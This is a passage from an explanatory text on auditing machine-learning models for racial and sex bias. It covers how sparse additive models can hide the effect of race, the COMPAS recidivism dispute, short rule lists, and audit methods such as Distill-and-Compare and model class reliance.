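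On Adult, EBM-BF is sparse only in comparison with the EBM and the two XGBoost models. Its density of 22.6 is higher than that of logistic regression, the lasso, FLAM and the spline model.

FLAM's curves suggest why the density score is a poor guide. FLAM shows no effect of length of stay in jail, while the spline model shows risk rising steeply with it. The spline model may exaggerate this effect, since Chang and colleagues found that it extrapolates too confidently where there are few cases. FLAM seems to have dropped length of stay and kept race, whereas EBM-BF cut back on race. The density score measures roughly how many features a model relies on, but an auditor needs to know which ones.

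Data preparation may also contribute to the contrast with FLAM. The EBM models received race as a single feature with a number for each category, while FLAM and the spline model received a separate yes-or-no feature for each one. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between the EBM and EBM-BF, because both used the same coding.

An experiment with simulated outcomes supports the same conclusion. Chang and colleagues kept the real features of six datasets but replaced the outcomes with ones generated from a known GAM, then measured how far each fitted model's curves lay from the true ones. They used five different generating models per dataset, scored the best algorithm 100 and the worst 0 each time, and kept each algorithm's worst score. These worst scores averaged 53.8 for FLAM, 52.2 for XGB, 38.1 for the EBM, 35.1 for the spline model and 22.8 for EBM-BF.

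EBM-BF recovers the true curves less well than the EBM, which supports the warning about it. But FLAM recovers them best despite having the second-lowest average density in the study, and XGB comes second even though it also picks the best feature at every step. So neither low density nor a best-first rule is enough to predict misleading curves. The six datasets did not include COMPAS or Adult, so it remains an open question how well any of these models recovers a true race effect.

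### Do sparse models predict worse for small groups?

The study also claims that sparse GAMs make larger errors for minorities. It measures error by cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. Lower is better. On COMPAS, predicting the average risk of 45.5% for everyone would produce a loss of 0.689, and the EBM's loss is 0.586.

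As well as fitting EBM-BF, the researchers refitted the EBM without race and then without sex, to see what a model loses when it cannot use the attribute at all. The last three columns give the change in loss relative to the full EBM:

| COMPAS group | People | EBM loss | EBM-BF | EBM without race | EBM without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | +0.49% | +0.10% | +0.23% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | +0.72% | +0.06% | +0.57% |
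| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | −0.02% | −0.01% | −0.23% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | +1.45% | +0.31% | +0.95% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | +6.48% | +6.08% | −1.14% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | −2.26% | +1.39% | −5.32% |
| Male | 4,997 | 0.591 | +0.41% | +0.18% | +0.06% |
| Female | 1,175 | 0.564 | +0.82% | −0.30% | +0.99% |

Chang and colleagues stress the increase in loss of about 6% for Asian defendants. It appears in both EBM-BF and the EBM without race, which fits the idea that EBM-BF does worse for this group because it ignores race. But the group has only 31 members, and both results concern the same people. If the losses come from the test sets, as the general procedure implies, each run's losses cover about five Asian defendants. The loss rose from 0.470 to 0.500, which adds up to about 0.93 over 31 people. A single defendant could account for that if the model's probability for the actual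 outcome fell from 50% to 20%.

The Native American group is smaller still, and its result is the opposite. The researchers write that the EBM has the lower loss for this group, but their table shows a lower loss for EBM-BF. They explain the result by saying that removing sex improves predictions for Native Americans and that EBM-BF gives sex little weight. But the group has only 11 people, or one or two per test set, so chance alone could explain the difference.

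Black defendants make up just over half of the data, and their loss rises by 0.72% under EBM-BF, while that of White defendants doesn't change. Black defendants account for roughly three quarters of the overall increase. Removing race from the EBM raises their loss by only 0.06%, while removing sex raises it by 0.57%, so EBM-BF's neglect of sex is a likelier cause than its neglect of race. All these changes are small, and the study doesn't report how much the group losses vary between runs. The racial groups in the table also add up to only 5,663 people. The other 509 are presumably the Hispanic defendants, who have their own category in the race curve but no reported loss.

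Adult has larger minorities, so chance matters less:

| Adult group | People | EBM loss | EBM-BF | EBM without race | EBM without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32,561 | 0.265 | +5.27% | +0.15% | +2.34% |
| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | +5.17% | +0.02% | +2.27% |
| Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | +5.37% | +0.98% | +4.77% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | 0.309 | +5.61% | +0.73% | +1.29% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | +7.13% | +5.61% | −1.62% |
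| Other | 271 | 0.137 | +19.05% | +1.04% | +0.47% |
| Male | 21,790 | 0.321 | +4.78% | +0.12% | +1.54% |
| Female | 10,771 | 0.152 | +7.39% | +0.26% | +5.78% |

Here EBM-BF is a worse model for everyone. Its overall loss is 5.27% higher, and for Black and Asian people the increase is within half a percentage point of that. Its AUC is only 0.2 points lower, but AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, while the loss also depends on the probabilities it predicts. Because the two models no longer fit equally well, the comparison is a weaker test of sparsity.

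Percentages also make the argument look stronger than it is when a group's loss is low to begin with. Women's loss rises by 7.39% and men's by 4.78%, but the absolute increase is 0.011 for women and 0.015 for men. For Black people it is 0.008 and for White people 0.014. Only the group labelled "Other" is clearly harmed more than the rest, with its loss rising from 0.137 to 0.164. A flat race curve cannot be the main reason, since removing race raises this group's loss by only 1.04%. EBM-BF must fail to capture something else that matters for these 271 people.

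The refitted models are better evidence than EBM-BF because they change one feature at a time. Removing race from the Adult model hardly changes the loss for White people but raises it by 5.61% for American Indians and Eskimos. Removing sex raises women's loss by 0.009 and men's by 0.005. A model without a sensitive attribute can therefore predict worse for a small group while its overall accuracy stays almost the same. However, these runs only test the effect of removing the sensitive attribute, and a sparse model may keep it and drop another feature.

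### The recommendation and its limits

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs. For finding possible bias in data, they prefer a dense one like the EBM, whose curves people can then investigate further. They ask developers to give future GAMs high feature density "to improve fairness and prevent bias masking".

The paper's overall ranking adds up each model's rank on six properties: accuracy, density, low statistical bias, recovery of true curves in the worst case, whether high accuracy implies faithful curves, and detection of anomalies in the data. The EBM has the best total, 12.5, followed by XGB with 13, FLAM with 17, the spline model with 22 and logistic regression with 25.5. XGB ranks only fourth of the five models on density. The paper concludes that tree-based models are denser than FLAM and the spline model, but this holds only for the EBM, since XGB's average of 18.8 is below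 the spline model's 19.3. The case for XGB therefore rests on its accuracy and faithful curves, and offers little support for density as a safeguard.

In an abstract on Microsoft's website, Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs only "for the kinds of problems and dataset sizes we worked with". They tested a few representative algorithms on common public datasets that were fairly large and had a manageable number of features. They left out small datasets, on which a smooth curve might do better.

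Given this finding, it makes sense for an auditor to fit a dense EBM alongside the model under review and compare their curves for the sensitive attributes. If the curves disagree, the flat one needs explaining. Two flat curves would still not rule out a gap between groups, because proxies can produce such a gap in a dense model too.

### Sparse EBMs and later comparisons

Developers have had good reasons to make EBMs sparser. A cyclic EBM has at least one term per feature, so with hundreds of features nobody can read the whole model. In *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, Dahlmann, Greenwell and Dhoble (2023) first fit an ordinary EBM, then run a lasso that uses each curve's contribution as a feature. The lasso multiplies each curve by a weight of zero or more. Curves with a weight of zero drop out, and the rest keep their shapes and change only in height.

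The researchers tried this on 1,822 patients with ALS, a progressive nerve disease, using 369 features to predict how fast the disease advances. The EBM had 379 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. The lasso kept 19 of these terms with little change in error, although the researchers chose the penalty using the same test data they used to measure that error.

Onset.Delta, a feature about the timing of the disease's onset, was important in the full model both through its own curve and through pairs with other features. The sparse model drops that curve but keeps all ten pairs, each of which includes Onset.Delta. Someone who looked only at the single-feature curves would conclude that onset doesn't matter, although the names of the pairs show that the model still uses it. If the feature were sex, an auditor who asked for "the curve for sex" would learn that there was none,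 even though the model still used sex through the pairs.

*ControlBurn* (2021) describes a feature-selection method that also works on EBMs. The method includes a decision tree with a penalty for splitting on a feature for the first time. When features are correlated, such a tree keeps splitting on the same one, which could be race or a proxy for it.

*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) pursues both feature selection and accuracy, and builds the selection into neural versions of GAMs. In its accuracy tests, one or the other of two such models beat the EBM and the other GAMs with feature pairs. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, the comparison by Kruschel and colleagues treated sparsity as a merit, making it one of six measures of interpretability, along with properties such as smoothness and linearity. A model with a flat curve for race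 could score better on such measures than one with a visible effect.

No published study appears to have replicated the race and sex comparison with current EBM software, whose default ratio of greedy to cyclic steps is 10 to 1. InterpretML's tuning advice is to try ratios from 0 to 20, with similar performance expected above 5, but this advice concerns predictive performance. The 2021 results are a reason to check the curves for sensitive attributes as well, both at a ratio of 0 and at the default.

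A replication would also need the same versions of the data, because COMPAS and Adult vary between papers. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses both in a comparison of additive models on 24 datasets. Its version of COMPAS has 6,167 defendants and nine features, and its version of Adult has 45,222 people and 13 features. With three more COMPAS features to spread its predictions across, a model could have different density scores and race curves.

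### A low importance for race in a neural network

A result in *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) shows that a small visible effect and a large group gap can occur together without deliberate sparsity. The paper presents a tool that checks a dataset for unfairness by training its own neural network on it. On Adult, the network has about 4,000 parameters and predicts 84.1% of cases correctly. Measured with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, the importance of education was 0.891, age 0.690, marital status 0.688 and race 0.010.

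The network nevertheless predicted a high income for one racial group only 0.564 times as often as for the other. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race influences the predictions indirectly, through correlated features.

People who are not White make up about 15% of Adult. In an additive model, an average importance of 0.010 would correspond to a difference of only about 0.04 in log-odds between them and White people. That is far too small to produce a ratio of 0.564, so other features would have to account for nearly all of the gap. However, the same average could hide a direct effect on a small group. A difference of 0.5 in log-odds that affected only 1% of people, about the share of American Indians and Eskimos in the data, would also give an importance of about 0.01.

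This evidence is weaker than the comparison of the EBM with EBM-BF. A neural network has no shape functions to read, and SHAP importance is a summary calculated after training. The tool also forms two groups by splitting each attribute's numerical scale at zero, which its developers acknowledge does not suit attributes with several categories, so the two groups need not correspond to any actual racial group. Since incomes in 1994 differed by race, even a network that predicted everyone's income correctly would have shown a gap.

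## Recidivism rules with two or three features and no race

EBM-BF, the sparse model of the COMPAS data, used race as an input, but its curve for race was nearly flat. The strongest argument for sparse models comes from much shorter recidivism rules that don't use race. A judge could memorize them, and they predict reoffending about as well as the commercial COMPAS score. Researchers developed them after a dispute over whether that score was racially biased.

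### What each side of the dispute counted

Northpointe, a company now named equivant, sells COMPAS to criminal justice agencies. The score runs from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the method article behind a 2016 investigation, compares the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County with their arrests over the next two years. It counts a medium or high score as a prediction that the person will reoffend. Its tables give these rates:

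| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (low score among those who reoffended) | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

ProPublica stressed the false positive rate. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have a medium or high score, and about three times as likely to have a high one. Northpointe answered that the score classifies both groups correctly at about the same rate, and the similar false discovery rates support this. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp agreed with Northpointe, concluding that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. ProPublica replied that things look very different to people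 the score wrongly marks as future criminals.

As in the loan example, both sets of figures are correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) gives a formula for the conflict. If $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, the false positive rate (FPR), false discovery rate (FDR) and false negative rate (FNR) always satisfy

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{FDR}}{1-\mathrm{FDR}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

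The first factor is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. Even if the other two factors were equal, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio is 1.9, so the difference in reoffending rates accounts for much but not all of the gap.

ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the cutoff date for the two-year sample, which lowers the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, but the false discovery rate for all defendants would rise from 39% to about 48%. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", but that is too strong for the false positive and false negative rates, which were central to the story.

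### Two features match the commercial score

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 462 online volunteers to predict reoffending from short descriptions of Broward County defendants. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* lists the seven facts in each description: sex, age, the charge, its degree, and three tallies of earlier offenses. The volunteers did about as well as COMPAS. Although nobody told them the defendants' race, their false positive rate was 37.1% for Black defendants and 27.2% for White defendants, according to PBS's *Criminal sentencing algorithm no more accurate than random people on the internet*. The COMPAS rates were 40.4% and 25.4%.

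Dressel and Farid then fitted a logistic regression to the seven features. It was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A second regression used only age and the total number of previous convictions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* describes it as almost identical to COMPAS in accuracy and bias, so ProPublica's complaint about error rates applies to it too. All these accuracy figures are modest, since predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right for 55% of the defendants in ProPublica's data.

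In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the COMPAS risk score has six inputs, and that most of the 137 items Dressel and Farid mentioned serve to assess defendants' needs. The company also suspected that they had tested their two-feature model on the data they used to build it. In a separate rejoinder, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues treated the study as a challenge to statistical prediction tools in general. But the two-feature regression is itself such a tool, so its success supports simple statistics at least as much as it counts against COMPAS. The main accuracy result held up in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, which repeated the experiment and reports accuracies of 64% for volunteers, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression.

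Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had meanwhile shown that the prediction does not even need arithmetic. Their algorithm, CORELS, produces a rule list, which is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. These are two of the lists it found for Broward County, where "priors" are earlier offenses and "yes" means that the person will reoffend within two years:

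| Step | List with three features | List with two features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man aged 18 to 20: yes | More than three priors: yes |
| 2 | Aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors: yes | Under 25 with two or three priors: yes |
| 3 | More than three priors: yes | Everyone else: no |
| 4 | Everyone else: no | |

CORELS minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. If a finished list already has a lower total, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. When nothing remains to search, the best list found provably has the lowest total on the training data of any list made from the candidate conditions. Greedy methods such as forward selection don't guarantee this.

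With $\lambda = 0.005$, the three-feature lists were right 66.5% of the time on data held back from training, against 66.0% for COMPAS. The standard deviations across ten test sets were 1.8 and 1.9 points, so the difference is not meaningful. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and priors, CORELS found the same list in all ten runs, and its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. These results largely answer equivant's doubt about testing, although the held-back cases came from the same county and years as the training data. Random forests and seven other methods were not more accurate by a statistically significant margin.

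Angelino and colleagues found that the rule lists, like COMPAS, had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants and much higher false negative rates for White defendants. They point out that Black defendants in the data are younger and have more recorded crimes, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for White defendants. The cutoff of three priors falls between those averages.

The penalty also limits which patterns can become rules. At $\lambda = 0.005$, a rule stays in the list only if it corrects the predictions for at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people in a sample of 6,172. A pattern confined to a group as small as the 11 Native American defendants in the COMPAS data could not become a rule, however strong it was.

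### Accounting for age before inferring a race effect

Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to predict who received a medium or high score, using race, sex, age, priors, the degree of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477 in log-odds, which ProPublica interpreted to mean that they were 45% more likely than comparable White defendants to get a higher score.

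Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reject this inference in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* because the regression handles age too crudely. ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for White defendants. Both ages fall in the middle band, so the regression treats them as the same, and any score difference due to those six years can end up in the race coefficient.

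Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct how the secret formula uses age. The documentation describes a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales, each built from questionnaire items. People with no criminal history, whose first arrest is the current one, should have the lowest possible score for their age, so the researchers plotted raw scores against age and traced the lower edge of the points. The edge bends, although the documentation implies a straight line. Up to about age 33, the edge falls by 0.056 points a year. The six-year age gap between the median defendants therefore accounts for about 0.34 points.

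They then subtracted this age curve from each score and tried to predict what was left, with and without race among the features. Rudin and colleagues report the typical error (root mean square error) in raw score points:

| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.463 |
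| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.461 | 0.447 |

They see little difference between the columns and suggest that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history. But a small change in average error can accompany a noticeable difference between groups. In a linear model, the drop in squared error equals the squared race coefficient times the variance in race that the other features leave unexplained. For a yes-or-no marker, that variance cannot exceed 0.25. If race entered as a single marker for Black defendants, the drop from 0.572 to 0.562 would require a coefficient of at least roughly 0.21, equivalent to being almost four years younger on the age curve.

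Such a difference could come from questionnaire items that are correlated with race. Rudin and colleagues list 26 items besides the two ages that go into the general score, but they had data for only four. The missing 22 concern work, education and drug use, and include how hard a person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The researchers acknowledge that such missing data may explain why they could not predict the rest of the score, and that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction.

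Their argument is therefore strong as a criticism of ProPublica's regression and weaker as a defense of COMPAS. It is also stronger for age than for criminal history, because race doesn't affect how old people are but can affect how often police stop and arrest them. When it does, controlling for criminal history hides part of the effect the auditor is looking for, as controlling for the postcode did in the constructed example.

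### Checking a single case

Rudin and colleagues' main conclusion is that courts should use transparent models whether or not COMPAS is biased, because people can at least check and debate them. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered wrong information into his COMPAS assessment. He later found the error but could not show that it had changed his score, because the formula is secret. With the two-feature list, a 30-year-old whose file records four priors when he has three can quickly show that the prediction should be "no".

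A reader can also spot strange results. One man in the Broward County data had the lowest possible COMPAS score for violence despite 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon. Rudin and colleagues suspect a data entry error but cannot confirm it.

The company argues that it needs secrecy to earn back the cost of developing a score. Rudin and colleagues answer that academics already produce equally accurate models for free. The journal published their article with six commentaries, including one by two representatives of Northpointe, and the researchers responded in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

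Courts already use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a short, public tool sponsored by the Arnold Foundation, to inform decisions about release before trial. It has nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six facts about past convictions, missed court dates and sentences to jail or prison. Race is not among them. Although the PSA is public, Angelino and colleagues mention that people have miscalculated its scores in serious cases, which led to a lawsuit. Rudin and colleagues describe a Californian who was released after a typing error in his criminal history on a very simple scoring system, and who then killed a bystander.

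Short forms leave less room for wrong entries, though the advantage is smaller than Rudin and colleagues claim. They write that an error rate of 1% per answer could put "multiple wrong entries on almost every person's questionnaire" if it has more than 100 questions. At that rate, if errors are independent, a form with 100 answers contains one error on average, and 63% of such forms contain at least one. The share with at least one error falls to 9% for forms with nine answers and 2% for forms with two.

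Because the lists are so short, small differences in the record can decide the outcome. Under the two-feature list, someone with two priors gets a "yes" the day before his 25th birthday and a "no" the day after. Yet a person with four priors gets the same prediction as one with forty. Angelino and colleagues warn against using their lists to make policy, partly because the lists don't account for how much harm each kind of error does.

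### What only data on the groups can tell

From the three-feature list alone, an auditor can work out exactly who gets each prediction. She can see that changing a defendant's recorded race would never change the prediction, and that sex matters directly, since a 19-year-old man with no priors gets a "yes" and a 19-year-old woman with no priors gets a "no". The two-feature list leaves out race because its developers let the search consider only age and priors, whereas in EBM-BF race may have been left out because other features were stronger.

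But as with the address curve in the loan model, the auditor cannot tell from the list how many people in each group it selects. Rudin and colleagues demonstrate this with a rule even shorter than those of CORELS, which predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate is about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants, and its false negative rate is about 10 points higher for White defendants. Although the rule uses neither race nor police records, the age difference between the groups is enough to produce both gaps.

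Nor does the list show whether a prediction is equally accurate for each group. QuantEcon's *Case Study* breaks down the Broward County data by age, sex and race:

| Share who reoffended | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 25 | 65% | 54% |
| Men aged 25 to 45 | 53% | 43% |
| Men over 45 | 43% | 29% |
| Women under 25 | 45% | 31% |
| Women aged 25 to 45 | 38% | 42% |
| Women over 45 | 23% | 24% |

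A rule based on these age bands and sex would give both groups in a row the same prediction, although their recorded outcomes differ in most rows. Priors may explain part of the difference. The second row also illustrates the incentive Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe. If race were not withheld, a developer who had only age band and sex could raise accuracy by adding it, because more than half of Black men aged 25 to 45 reoffended and fewer than half of White men that age did.

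Studies of other tools in use show why an auditor needs data on outcomes. ProPublica's review of earlier research describes a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release program, in which the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a risk score, wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of White men. It also describes a 2016 study by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp of the federal courts' Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which helps officers decide how closely to supervise people after release. Among 34,000 federal offenders, Black offenders had higher average scores, but Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that the differences were not due to bias. As in the COMPAS dispute, a higher average score and a higher rate of wrongful flags are different findings, and an auditor can find the first without measuring the second.

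Outcome data can also mislead, because all these studies measure arrests or charges rather than offenses. Suppose police catch people in group A for two of every three offenses and people in group B for one of every three. After six offenses each, a 30-year-old from A has four priors and one from B has two. The two-feature list flags only the person from A. If both then commit one more offense, the person from A is twice as likely to be arrested for it, so the list looks accurate in the records. Neither the rule nor a table of error rates by race would reveal the difference in policing. To detect it, an auditor would need evidence about offending that does not come from the police, such as victim surveys or anonymous self-reports.

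## Auditing recidivism scores by comparing several models

The COMPAS formula is secret, so an auditor cannot read it as she could the two-feature rule list. She has only the scores, some of the facts behind them and a record of later arrests. Even when she can read a model, its curves may be inconclusive, since the EBM and EBM-BF predicted reoffending about equally well but had different curves for race. Several research teams have therefore designed audits that compare models.

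### One model for the score, another for the outcomes

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fits two additive models to the same records. The mimic model predicts each person's score from the secret formula, and the outcome model predicts whether the person reoffended. Both are tree-based GAMs, so the auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for a feature from the mimic model's. Where the difference is positive, the score assigns more risk to that value than the recorded outcomes support.

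The two models must use a common scale. COMPAS scores rise in a nearly straight line with the log-odds of reoffending, but for two other scores the researchers first had to learn a transformation that made the relationship linear. To separate real differences from noise, they split the data repeatedly, trained both models on each split and drew a 95% band around the difference between the curves. The 95% level applies to each point separately, so someone who scans many points should expect some false alarms.

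Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose inputs they knew. One was a published formula for New York police stops that gives 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances. The mimic model recovered those weights and gave zero to every other feature. Another was a Chicago police risk score that used eight of the 16 features the police released with it. The mimic model's curves were almost flat for the other eight, which included race and sex.

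A flat race curve in the mimic model is good evidence that a score does not use race as an input, but the score can still be racially biased in other ways. In the constructed example, the score built without the group marker has a gap of 7.5 points between groups, yet a mimic model of it would show no effect of group. This contradicts Tan and colleagues' suggestion that the curve also shows whether a score is biased in these other ways.

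Comparing the mimic model with the outcome model can still expose the proxy, because the postcode slope would be 7.5 in the mimic model and only 5 in the outcome model. But an auditor who looks only at the race curves will miss the proxy.

### What the comparison found in COMPAS

The mimic and outcome models for COMPAS show similar effects for the number of priors over most of its range, but different effects for race. The score rates Black defendants as riskier, and White defendants as less risky, than the recorded outcomes warrant. It also overstates women's risk and understates men's relative to those outcomes. Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes may reflect discrimination against Black people, in which case the comparison understates the problem.

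The two age curves are close for ages 20 to 70. At 18 and 19, the mimic model predicts low risk, whereas the outcome model predicts close to its highest risk. This may be because COMPAS is too simple. When the researchers allowed interactions between pairs of features, very young age interacted strongly with sex, charge degree and length of stay. A formula without these interactions might compensate by lowering the predicted risk for all teenagers.

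The evidence is weaker for the oldest people. The final paper reports a disagreement above age 70, but an earlier version, *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, found too little evidence for one. Only 0.5% of the sample, about 31 people, were that old. The earlier version also reported that COMPAS rated Native Americans as high risk although their outcomes suggested low risk. The data included only 11 Native Americans, and the final paper does not discuss this result.

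### Inputs missing from the data

According to the earlier paper, COMPAS does not take race as an input, yet the mimic model's race curve is not flat, probably because race is a proxy for the missing questionnaire answers. Tan and colleagues devised a test for such gaps in the data. Suppose the score uses a fact about employment that also predicts reoffending but is missing from the auditor's data. Both of her models will then tend to make larger errors for the same people, so their errors will be correlated.

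For COMPAS, the 95% interval for this correlation is 0.10 to 0.13. For the police scores and a Lending Club loan score, the intervals include zero or come within 0.01 of it. The mimic model's fit also suggests that inputs are missing. The model's typical error is 2.0 points on the ten-point scale, and a random forest does no better. Since the scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, the mimic model leaves about half their variance unexplained. Adding 3,000 people to the training data lowered the error only to 1.98.

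The test detects a missing input only if that input helps predict outcomes. If an answer raised Black defendants' scores but had nothing to do with reoffending, it would affect the mimic model's errors but not the outcome model's, and the correlation could stay at zero.

The race result therefore applies to defendants who are similar on six recorded features. COMPAS scores Black defendants higher than outcomes in this group justify, but the comparison cannot identify which questionnaire items are responsible or whether those items are legitimate.

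### How much a model relies on race

A different approach is to ask how much any good model could depend on race. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start with a measure for a single model. They scramble a feature by giving each person someone else's value, which breaks its link with the outcome but keeps the same mix of values. The model's reliance on the feature is

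$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{average error after scrambling}}{\text{average error before scrambling}}$$

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling leaves the error unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the error. Fisher and colleagues then consider every model of a chosen type whose error is within a fixed tolerance of a reference model's. This collection is called a Rashomon set, and model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in it.

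The constructed example shows how to read these numbers. Let the group marker stand for race, and suppose that it now adds 2 points to risk instead of 10, while the noise has a variance of 61.75. The most accurate linear model has coefficients of 2 on race and 5 on the postcode. Two other models are slightly less accurate than that one and exactly as accurate as each other:

| | Model A | Model B |
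|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on race | 0 | 4 |
| Slope on postcode | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Mean squared error | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Mean squared error after scrambling race | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Reliance on race | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Group gap | 5.5 | 8.5 |

An auditor can conclude from model A's reliance of 1.00 that changing a person's recorded race would not change the prediction, but not that the groups receive similar predictions, because the postcode still produces a gap of 5.5 points. Model B's reliance of 1.08 shows that it uses race directly. Here, even an 8% increase in error corresponds to a difference of four points between two people with the same postcode but different recorded races.

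Among all linear models with an error of at most 62.5, reliance on race ranges from 1.00 to about 1.09. The lower end shows that a developer can reach this accuracy without using race. The upper end is the most that any linear model this accurate can rely on race, including one the auditor has never seen. If the lower end were above 1, every model in the set would use race, and a developer who wanted to leave it out would have to accept a larger error or try another type of model.

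### The range for COMPAS

Fisher and colleagues applied the measure to COMPAS scores for violent reoffending, using 3,373 Black and White defendants from Broward County. They fitted flexible nonlinear models to predict the score from age, priors, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex. They used 500 of the records to choose the type of model, a reference model and a tolerance of 10% of the cross-validated error. They calculated reliance on the other 2,873, scrambling race and sex together:

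| Features scrambled | Reliance of the reference model | Range over the set | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

They conclude that race and sex play between no role and a modest role in the score, and matter less than the other three features. The ranges for the two groups of features do not overlap, which supports the ranking, but the bootstrap intervals, which allow for sampling error, overlap between 1.62 and 1.73. "Modest" also understates the upper limit, at which scrambling race and sex would raise the error by more than half. Because the researchers scrambled race and sex together, the range for race alone is unknown.

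Applying the range to COMPAS itself requires assuming that at least one model in the set relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on their unrecorded proxies. Nobody outside the company can check this assumption. Fisher and colleagues also treat priors as an acceptable feature, though they acknowledge the problem of unequal arrest rates.

This result is compatible with the race difference that Tan and colleagues found, because a model can treat the groups differently, as model B does, even if race adds little to its accuracy.

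The range of one feature's importance also does not show how features can replace each other. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) therefore records the importance of all features at once for each good model. In data on 7,214 Broward County defendants, some good logistic models and some good decision trees did not rely on race. Race tended to be important only in models where criminal history was not. This substitution between a sensitive attribute and its proxy makes bias masking possible.

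### How far one curve can move

Reliance is a single number per feature, but the reader of a GAM looks at curves. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to explore all the curves that fit nearly as well as the best ones. Each curve is a series of steps, so a model is a list of step heights. A model's total loss combines prediction error, a penalty on large heights and a penalty on the number of steps. The set of good models contains every model whose total loss is below a threshold, typically 1% above the minimum.

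If the positions of the steps are fixed, the loss is shaped like a bowl around the best model, and the good models form a rounded region at the bottom. Zhong and colleagues approximate this region with an ellipsoid, an oval in many dimensions. They base its initial shape on the bowl's curvature at the lowest point, then enlarge it, with a penalty when models sampled from it exceed the loss threshold. The sparser models in which two neighbouring steps have the same height lie on a flat slice of the ellipsoid, and this slice is itself a smaller ellipsoid. A formula computes the slice in under a thousandth of a second, whereas fitting a new ellipsoid took about 300 to 1,100 seconds, so the researchers can examine many sparser models quickly.

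The clearest example from Zhong and colleagues is the oxygen measure from intensive care, whose curve dropped at 332 in the EBM that Chang and colleagues studied. Zhong's team drew 10,000 good models and found that the curve jumped downward near that value in 7,012 of them and upward in some of the others. The team suggests that the jump varies so much because it covers only 0.012% of the patients, about three of 24,508.

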